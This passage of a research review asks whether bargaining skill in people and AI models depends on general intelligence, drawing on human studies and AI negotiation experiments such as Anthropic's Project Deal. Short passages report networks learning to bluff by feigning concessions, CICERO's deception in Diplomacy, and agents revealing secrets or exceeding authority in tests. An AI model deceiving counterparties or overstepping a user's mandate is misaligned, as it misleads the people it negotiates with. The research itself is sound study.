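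Attitudes may predict success better than mental abilities do. According to Elfenbein's 2015 review, people who expect to do well and feel comfortable negotiating consistently do better, and these attitudes are also the easiest characteristics to change. If changing them improves results, people could become better negotiators without becoming more intelligent, which is what separability claims. But the correlation alone can't show that the attitudes cause the better results, because people who negotiate well have good reason to feel confident.

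Preparation may also help. In *From Preparation to Performance*, conscientious people claimed more value in two samples totaling 566 participants, and a separate study found that they spent more time planning. Earlier work, including both of Barry and Friedman's experiments and the studies that Sharma and colleagues combined, had found little effect of conscientiousness. The disagreement shows that studies in this field can easily miss a real effect or find a false one.

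### How much a weak correlation can hide

Most of these studies score each person on a single deal, which is a poor measure of skill. The more luck affects the scores, the lower their correlation with intelligence will be, even if the underlying skill depends heavily on intelligence.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know how reliable each measure is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, so it would be 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure luck. The corrected correlation is:

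corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and negotiation results. The intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and a single negotiation has a reliability of 0.4. Multiplying the reliabilities gives 0.36, and the square root of that is 0.6. Dividing 0.20 by 0.6 gives a corrected correlation of 0.33.

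A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a negotiation in which people can create value, given the 46% that Elfenbein and her colleagues found among MBA students. It may be too high for simple haggling, where the twin study found that much depends on who is paired with whom. With these two reliabilities, a study would find a correlation of only 0.6 even if intelligence and negotiation skill were the same thing.

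Researchers can also reduce the problem by scoring people on several deals. If the deals are equally reliable and people face different opponents, the average score over four deals has a reliability of about 0.73. The correlation in the same study would then be about 0.27 instead of 0.20.

The correction makes intelligence look more important, but not dominant. A correlation of 0.33 means that intelligence accounts for about 11% of the variation in lasting skill, compared with 4% for a correlation of 0.20. The correction also magnifies any error in the original figure. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.38, and the correction widens this range to about 0 to 0.64.

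A second problem is that students on the same course tend to be similar in intelligence. GMAT scores run from 200 to 800, with an average of about 500. Barry and Friedman's students averaged about 600, and roughly two thirds of them would have been within 60 points of that. When everyone in a sample scores about the same, differences in bargaining results depend more on luck and personality and less on intelligence.

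Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points in the wider population but only 60 in the sample. If intelligence affects results in the same way at every level, a correlation of 0.20 among the students corresponds to about 0.32 in the wider population.

Schlegel and colleagues doubted that this explained their result, because scores varied more on their reasoning test than on their emotion tests. But the tests used different questions, so their spreads aren't directly comparable. The explanation depends instead on how much the participants varied compared with people in general.

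Even after correcting for both problems, the results don't show that intelligence is a major advantage in haggling over a price. With the reliabilities and spreads above, the two corrections together would raise Barry and Friedman's correlation from 0.09 to about 0.25 for buyers and from 0.02 to about 0.06 for sellers. A narrow range of intelligence also can't explain why intelligence predicted joint gains but not prices, because the students in the two experiments had almost the same average and spread of test scores. If haggling is a much noisier measure of skill than writing a contract clause, that could explain part of the difference.

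Laboratory studies may understate the role of individual differences for other reasons too. Sharma and colleagues found stronger effects in real settings than in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whom to deal with, and Elfenbein's 2021 article treats this choice as one way individual differences affect results. A good negotiator may gain a lot by avoiding the wrong opponent, but an experiment that assigns opponents at random can't measure that gain.

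These studies also provide little evidence about agents that differ far more in ability than students do. All business students can follow the instructions, and none can work through a million possible deals. AI models vary much more widely, so intelligence could matter more among them than among people.

### Intelligence in repeated games

Economists have also studied whether intelligence helps people cooperate when they meet the same partner repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups with higher or lower scores on a reasoning test. Members of each group then played repeated games with one another, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain in the short run by cheating.

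The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger loss later. Conscientiousness and agreeableness also mattered, but their effects faded as people gained experience.

An example shows why reasoning might matter here. Suppose each player earns 40 points a round when both cooperate and 20 when neither does. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 50 in that round, but the partner never cooperates again. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, a player who keeps cooperating with a willing partner can expect 160 points, while one who cheats immediately can expect only 110. Cheating gains 10 points now but loses an expected 60 later, so a player who considers only the current round will wrongly choose to cheat.

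If the chance of another round is only 25%, cheating becomes slightly better than cooperating, at about 57 points to 53. An intelligent player then has no reason to cooperate except kindness. So intelligence seems to help people notice when cooperating earns more points, but it doesn't make them cooperative in general.

Sorting people into groups by intelligence can reveal a benefit of intelligence that testing individuals could miss. If intelligent people cooperate more, their partners benefit too, so an intelligent person in a less able group might earn no more than anyone else there. A researcher who looked only at differences within that group could conclude that intelligence was useless. Similarly, Barry and Friedman would have missed most of the benefit of intelligence if they had measured only each negotiator's own gains.

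But cooperating in these games is much simpler than negotiating. In the prisoner's dilemma, players don't have to discover what their partner wants, think of possible deals or persuade anyone. They also don't have to agree on how to split the gains, because the obvious way to cooperate gives both the same number of points. The AI agents that Stastny and colleagues trained cooperated with unfamiliar partners more successfully in this game than in asymmetric ones.

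The ability to look ahead is most useful when people are tempted to break a deal they have already made, and less useful when they are still choosing between deals.

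## Whether more capable AI models negotiate better

AI models vary more in ability than business students, and each model can go through thousands of negotiations, which averages out much of the luck that made the human results less clear. If bargaining results don't rise with general ability, experiments on AI models should show that.

### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for staff at its San Francisco office. In short interviews, 69 employees told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals with one another, and nobody could intervene while the market was running.

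Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Both models came out in autumn 2025. Each person brought the same goods and instructions to all four markets, so any advantage for Opus users can't have come from owning better goods.

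The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals derived from the p-values Anthropic reported.

| Result | Effect of Opus | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | $0.26 to $5.10 more |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | $0.48 to $4.42 less |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher |

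Two extra deals each is a lot, since people averaged about five in the market whose deals they actually carried out. The price advantages are also sizeable next to an average price of $20. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in different markets, for $65 with Opus but $38 with Haiku. Opus sometimes gained by asking for more at the start. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and rival buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

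The price advantage is value claiming, because whatever one side gains on an item, the other side loses. By these estimates, if the buyer and the seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. The extra deals could represent new value, but some may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The market with real exchanges, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The other three markets averaged 199, although two included Haiku agents.

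Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, while others asked theirs to be nice. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, their advantage fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

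Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate for buyers told to be tough is compatible with anything from saving $3.30 an item to paying $4.50 more, and a saving of $3.30 would be larger than the benefit of having Opus.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, makes the conclusion more convincing. Employees' agents traded books, and the company re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. However, the market was limited mainly by how little agents knew about their owners' tastes after a five-minute chat, so better negotiators would have fixed only part of the problem.

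### Losses that people didn't notice

The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Their satisfaction barely differed either. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 42% to 76%, so the survey may have missed a real difference.

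Anthropic had shown these people the results of all four markets before they answered. In an ordinary market they would be even less likely to notice, because the owner of the bike would see only the $38, not the $65.

A business can end up selling for less if its AI agent is weaker than the buyer's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real cars, electronic devices and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models in the test, the final price averaged about 6% below retail. When the seller used the much older GPT-3.5 against DeepSeek-R1, it was about 17% below retail.

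Those extra 11 percentage points can eliminate most of a seller's profit. One car, a Toyota Camry, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discounts above, its seller would make about $3,750 with DeepSeek-R1 and about $720 with GPT-3.5. Weak buyers lost much less, paying only 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Bargaining results and benchmark scores

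Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models with higher benchmark scores bargain better. They gave each model a negotiation score by averaging three measures, each expressed in standard deviations from the average model: the discount it won as a buyer, how little discount it gave as a seller, and its total profit as a seller. A model that was 1.2 standard deviations above average as a buyer, 0.6 above at holding its price and 0.9 above in profit would score 0.9.

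This score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 0.87 with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If these figures are accurate, general capability accounts for most of the differences in bargaining between models.

But they come from very few models. The tournament had nine, and the correlations seem to rest on six, the number in a companion analysis that uses the same score. To work out how far chance could have shifted a correlation r among n models, statisticians convert it to

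z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.93, z is 1.66, and with six models the standard error is 0.58. The 95% range for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.53 to 2.79. Converting those limits back into correlations gives a range from about 0.48 to 0.99. The table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons.

| Negotiation score compared with | Correlation | 95% range with six models |
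|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.93 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.80 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| Model size | 0.53 | −0.49 to 0.94 |

The link between MMLU and bargaining could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect, but it is very unlikely to be zero. If all nine models contributed, the range would be 0.70 to 0.99. The ranges for MMLU, mathematics and size overlap too much to show that MMLU predicts bargaining better than the other two.

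The real uncertainty is even larger, because the formula treats the models as unrelated when several came from the same company. The tournament also included GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, alongside models released as late as April 2025, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in both roles. Including one old model that is weak both in general and at negotiating can greatly raise a correlation among six models.

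The ranking also depends on what the score includes. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than most, so GPT-4.1 earned the most in total. A low deal rate isn't always a fault, because in a fifth of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and both agents should have walked away.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues controlled for the models' age by having six sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, haggle with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger Qwen models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Because the Qwen models share a release date, a design and much of their training, the larger ones probably got better prices because they are more capable.

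*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) found a looser link between benchmark scores and bargaining success among six models, mostly from 2024. A seller with a cost of 40 haggled with a buyer who would pay up to 60. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. Over 1,737 games, models with higher benchmark scores tended to win more often, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar MMLU scores (85.4 and 85.9), but GPT-4-Turbo won 8% of its games as a seller and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 60%.

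For the five models with a listed MMLU score, the correlation between that score and the win rate is about 0.73 for sellers and 0.48 for buyers. With only five models, both correlations could have arisen by chance.

The personality Jeon and colleagues assigned to each agent mattered nearly as much as the model. Competitive sellers won 65% of their games, while altruistic sellers won 15%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that instructions made little difference. Telling an agent to be altruistic changes its goal, whereas Anthropic compared people who wanted tough bargaining with others who mostly still wanted a good price.

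### Agreement, delay, efficiency and division

When two agents bargain only over price, the better one mainly gains at the other's expense. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested whether capable models also create more value, using a problem in which a buyer and a seller must agree on both a quantity and a payment. The seller makes goods for 30 each, and the buyer resells them for 60. Unsold goods are worthless, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

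The best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If the two sides compromise on 60, they lose about 17% of the possible surplus when demand is high and 38% when it is low. To create the most value, the contract therefore has to reflect the buyer's private information about demand. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, which is wrong for either level of demand, so the agents needed further rounds to correct it.

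The study tested a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. OpenAI's weak model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and its strong one was GPT-5.2, from late 2025. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The last column shows what perfectly rational players would do.

| Result | Weak models | Middling models | Strong models | Rational players |
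|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounds of bargaining | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Surplus captured, ignoring delay | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Surplus captured, counting delay | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lose money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

More capable models were clearly more efficient, meaning that together they captured a larger share of the possible surplus. Loss-making deals almost disappeared among them and came mainly from two older models that don't reason step by step before they answer. More capable models also reached agreement slightly more often, but even the weak models nearly always agreed.

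The strong models spent more rounds looking for a good contract, and their advantage disappeared once the study penalized delay. The penalty was large, since a party lost between 10% and 60% of the deal's value with each extra round. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a real firm might lose almost nothing by letting them continue.

Capability accounted for less than 5% of the total variation in efficiency. All the experiment's conditions together explained only 7%, and capability accounted for 66% of that. The implied correlation between capability and efficiency in a single negotiation is about 0.22, no stronger than many of the human results. This probably understates the link because the calculation left out the loss-making deals. The averages in the table show a clearer pattern because each one covers hundreds of negotiations.

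Capability accounted for 8% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided, while the patience that the researchers assigned to each side accounted for 90%. This comparison couldn't have shown a stronger agent taking advantage of a weaker one, because each model bargained with itself. The researchers therefore also had GPT-5.2 bargain with the less capable GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

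| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The more capable model gets a larger share whether it is buying or selling. Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raises a buyer's share by about 3 or 10 points, depending on the seller, and a seller's share by about 7 or 14 points, depending on the buyer. Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's.

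The pattern is less clear when the models come from different companies. In matches between the strongest models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while GPT-5.2 averaged 55% and 43%. A model that is excellent at creating value can evidently still be poor at claiming it, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller but captured 98.7% of the possible surplus when it bargained with itself.

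*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a model's maker can matter more than its capability. However, the study sorted models by their place in each company's product range rather than by a common benchmark, so Qwen3-Max may have been less capable than its two rivals.

### Models released in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2026. Each model negotiated prices 1,800 times against the same simulated opponent. The opponent's offers followed fixed rules, so no model's result depended on how well the other models bargained. The table shows some of the results for negotiations in which a deal was possible.

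| Negotiator | Reached a deal | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% |
| Simple rule that concedes 30% at a time | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The newer models did far better than GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Among the top models, though, newer and larger ones weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 got a smaller share than its predecessor, by a margin too large to be luck. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small Google model, did as well as Google's much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro and better than GPT-5.5.

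The differences between the leading models also seem to be stable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with those of real Amazon products, the ranking of the eleven models they retested stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.90). Some models are therefore consistently better at this kind of haggling, and their general capability doesn't explain the difference well.

General capability and bargaining skill are correlated across language models as a group, since bargaining results have improved greatly from one generation to the next. But general capability is a poor predictor of which of two leading models will get the better price.

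Liu (2026, *Faithful Delegates?*) also used a scripted opponent, testing 17 models from 2025 and 2026 on consumer disputes such as refund claims. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority or giving away its user's secrets. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the success rate rose from 25% for the smallest model to 75% and 71% for the two largest. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, it rose from 7% for the smallest to 50% for the second largest. The largest model's success rate was 28%, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

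Neither trend was statistically significant. The five Gemma models ranked almost perfectly in order of size, but a random ordering of five models would be at least that close to perfect, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Liu also ran the models without extended reasoning, so they may do better with it.

Simple programs have outperformed language models with much broader abilities in two bargaining tests, which weakens the link between general ability and bargaining skill. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer beat GPT-4o-mini. In Liu's test, a program that follows a few careful rules captured 70% of the surplus available to a faithful agent, while the best language model captured 32%. Liu wrote the program knowing how the test creates its scenarios, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even so, an agent clearly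 doesn't need general intelligence to haggle well in a familiar setting.

### Bargains these tests leave out

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so it is hard to tell why they bargain better. For example, developers may have trained them on tasks that resemble negotiation. The Qwen2.5 experiment is better evidence of the effect of capability itself, but it covers only one family of models, which is now more than two years old.

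Most of the tests involve haggling over a single price. In people, intelligence seemed to help with finding better deals but hardly at all with haggling, whereas more capable AI models also get better prices. This may be because weak models make mistakes that few business students would make, such as accepting a loss in one deal out of five. Once a model can avoid such mistakes, further gains in capability may help it less.

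A model's results also depend on its opponent. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got 91% of the surplus against a copy of itself but about 60% against the strongest models of the other two companies. Testing models against the same scripted opponent makes comparisons fairer, but a model that does well against one script could still do badly against an opponent that adapts.

None of these experiments rigorously tests whether models can avoid a damaging breakdown in negotiations. The three companies' strongest models reached agreement in all 1,440 of their matches with one another, which is encouraging because the models were developed separately. But if the true failure rate were 0.2%, there would still be about a 6% chance of no failures in that many matches. That rate would matter a great deal if each failure meant a war, even though it would hardly matter for supply contracts.

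The agents also had up to ten rounds to revise their demands, and those that failed to agree got nothing. They could not bind themselves to a demand before the talks began. An agent that compromises readily when it can revise its demands might still commit to one that clashes with its opponent's, the kind of breakdown that concerned Macé and co-authors.

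## Errors that persist in AI negotiators, and what training changes

To find out whether bargaining skill can be separated from general ability, researchers have to change how an AI system bargains and see what else changes. The oldest evidence comes from systems that could do little besides negotiate.

### Systems built for one game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging typed messages. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each side, but the two sides valued the items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

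The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two improvements. One was practice against a fixed copy of the imitator, with training that reinforced whatever led to high scores. The other was planning before each turn. The network drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table shows how each version did against people.

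| Version | Its average score | People's average score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With practice and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The last version outscored the people it faced but earned no more overall than the imitator had. It averaged 8.0 points in completed deals, compared with the imitator's 6.2, but people often preferred no deal to giving in to it. Against the imitator, the same version averaged 8.3 points and reached a deal 94% of the time, so practice against this much easier opponent had rewarded a stubbornness that worked badly on people.

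Practice and planning also raised the proportion of Pareto-efficient deals with people from 66% to 82%, and the networks learned to bluff. In one conversation, a network that earned points only for hats first asked for the books too. It then gave them up as if this were a concession, and got all 10 of its points.

CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy, a much harder game. Seven players represent European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate alliances, often break them, and try to capture territory. CICERO's planning module chose its moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit them. If the plan was to help Germany take Sweden, for example, the message to Germany would offer support there. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), CICERO scored more than twice the human average in an online league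 and ranked in the top 10% of those who played several games.

Wongkamjan and colleagues doubted that negotiation explained this success. They ran 180 games between copies of CICERO in which three of the seven players could send messages and the other four could not. In some games, the three sent only random messages from old games. When they sent meaningful messages instead, each gained at most 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Messages could matter more against people, since copies with the same planner may have little need to talk. But in two dozen games that included people, CICERO won nearly every time, even though it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players.

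CICERO shows that a specialised system can win a game full of bargaining, but its record is stronger evidence of its planning than of its skill with other players. The *Deal or No Deal?* networks are better evidence that bargaining skill can be separated from general intelligence, because training changed how they bargained and they had almost no other abilities. They don't show that developers can change how a general-purpose model bargains without affecting the other things it does.

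### Errors in general-purpose models

Large language models know far more than these systems did, but they still make odd mistakes. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in three bargaining games. GPT-4.1 mini scores about as well as GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks, but it did much worse at haggling over a price.

The researchers' main concern was anchoring, in which the first number mentioned influences the result too much. They had models haggle with copies of themselves 100 times over a good that cost the seller 20 to 40 and was worth 60 to 80 to the buyer. The seller's opening offer closely predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

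These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Ríos and colleagues expressed each price as a fraction of the distance from the seller's cost to the buyer's value. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45. If the good costs the seller 20 and is worth 60 to the buyer, the opening offer is 75% of the way along and the final price 62.5%. If it costs 40 and is worth 80, the figures are 25% and 12.5%. The two percentages are then correlated even though every opening offer and every final price is the same. Sellers did open at 50 very often, whatever their costs, which is itself an error.

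A better test is to change only the opening offer. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this in negotiations over a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, three older Gemini models paid between $5 and $15 less on average. Opening offers therefore seem to matter, though a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost may reasonably treat the asking price as a clue to it.

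Ríos and colleagues also found that the size of the surplus affected who got more of it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained with itself, the seller got more if the surplus was below about 50, and the buyer got more if it was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the switch came at about 65. There is no obvious good reason for the switch, since the two sides' patience and alternatives had not changed.

Failing to respond to bargaining power is a more serious error. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated the same house sale in an earlier experiment. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled halfway, at $230,000. When each model played both sides, two typically settled at $225,000, and the other two at $226,300 and $228,500. Some sellers revealed their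 lowest price early, against their instructions.

A low price isn't a failure for the pair as a whole, so the researchers also varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, for four of the six situations.

| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
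| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

Prices should be higher in the first two rows than in the last two. GPT-4.1-mini's were slightly higher, and two models' prices didn't change. With o4-mini, a buyer who was in no hurry and had other houses to choose from paid the maximum, and a seller in high demand got little more than the minimum.

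Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish that. The wording of the task may also have contributed to the low prices. The buyer's instructions in these scenarios gave $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that opened there was partly following them.

Another error is to split everything evenly when a trade would be better for both sides. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had agents divide two goods, each worth twice as much to one side as to the other. Giving each good to the side that valued it more produced a combined 400 points, and splitting both in half produced 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two Llama models bargained in free conversation, their completed deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum, so they gained almost nothing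 from trading. Requiring formal offers raised the larger model's average to about 83% but hardly helped the smaller one.

This is weak evidence about current systems, because both models are small and the researchers ran only 30 negotiations per condition. The strongest models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* captured nearly all of the surplus in a different problem that also had two terms to settle.

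Accepting a loss also seems to be a mistake that weaker models make. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models, including many in which no price could suit both sides. In those cases, GPT-4.1 sold to OpenAI's o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, while o3 never sold at a loss.

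In the same tournament, o3 avoided the problem that the *Deal or No Deal?* networks had with people. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster. It got 77% of the surplus in its completed sales and reached a deal in 96% of the cases where one was possible, both the highest of any seller. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had the worst results on both measures.

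### Teaching a model to bargain

Oh and colleagues tried to improve buyers by including a score for judging deals in their instructions. The score, which has a maximum of 3, combines the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. The researchers chose the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. Buyers given the score tended to estimate the seller's position explicitly. One reasoned that the seller's cost was probably about $400, so a price of $450 would give the buyer half of the surplus.

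When a single product was for sale, the instructions raised the average score of five older models from 1.16 to 1.58 against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. Six newer models improved from 1.58 to 1.75 against DeepSeek-V3.2. Even GPT-5.1 in reasoning mode improved slightly, from 2.00 to 2.13.

The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on negotiations that people had preferred. Its score barely changed when there was one product, but rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when there were several. The share of those multi-product negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 65% to 93%. The seller was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not appeared in the training.

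The instructions told the buyers how they would be graded, which may explain some of the gain. The score also counts a low price twice, as a share of the surplus and as a reduction from the opening offer. However, Oh and colleagues report that the buyers' actual prices and profits also improved with the instructions.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* measured the surplus directly. The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 had bargained with itself. They then tested them against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. The table shows the smaller model's results as a buyer when a profitable deal was possible. The last column is the product of the previous two.

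| Opponent | Stage | Share of surplus in completed deals | Deals reached | Share of all available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Before training | 22% | 54% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | After imitation | 41% | 70% | 28% |
| o3-mini | Before training | 11% | 57% | 6% |
| o3-mini | After imitation | 36% | 70% | 25% |

The smaller model thus got more than twice as much from GPT-4.1 and about four times as much from o3-mini. The larger model learned to hold out for too much when selling, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. It got a larger share of the surplus in each completed sale, at most about 68%, but because fewer sales closed, that came to 34% of all the available surplus, down from 38% before training.

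A second stage of training undid most of these changes. The models practised against GPT-4.1 and received a reward that depended partly on their share of the surplus. That part of the reward was zero whether a model walked away or accepted a loss, so it gave the models little reason to prefer a justified refusal to a bad deal. The larger model went back to closing 99% of its sales to GPT-4.1, and its share of the surplus fell to about where it had started. Before any training, the smaller model had sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss 4% of the time when no profitable deal existed. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and the second stage brought it back to 4%.

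Training can therefore make the same model a better or worse negotiator, which is most of the separability claim. The claim also requires general ability to stay the same, but the main results of both studies cover only bargaining, with no general benchmark before and after training. Copying DeepSeek-R1's haggling is unlikely to have made Qwen3 better at chemistry, but such narrow training might have made it worse. Some of the smaller model's improvement may also have come from learning to use the test's formal commands correctly, which is not really a bargaining skill.

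Changing only the instructions avoids the first of these problems because the model stays the same. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, entrants' instructions alone changed how many deals agents closed and how much value they claimed. Shah and colleagues report that agents who came across as warm were also better at creating value. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that its employees' requests for tough or friendly bargaining had little effect, but those were brief preferences, whereas the competition's entrants were designing agents to win.

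Good instructions may only bring out skill the model already had. This makes no practical difference to a firm that wants a better negotiator, but it matters to someone who wants to know the limits of what a model can do, since a poor result with one set of instructions doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. Some of the differences between the competition's agents may also reflect their aims.

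### When reasoning makes models less generous

Reasoning can change how a model uses its abilities as well as how good they are. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game, in which each of four players either keeps its money or contributes it to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. The table shows how often models contributed in 100 trials.

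| Models without and with explicit reasoning | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it answered. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33% of the time.

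A model that contributes less to a shared pot after thinking about it isn't necessarily making a mistake. A player who contributes £100 adds £200 to the pot and gets back £50, so anyone who cares only about their own money should keep the £100. Anyone who cares about the group's total should contribute, because that turns £100 into £200. The arithmetic is equally easy in both cases, so the model has probably given more weight to its own gain, which is a change of disposition rather than a loss of skill.

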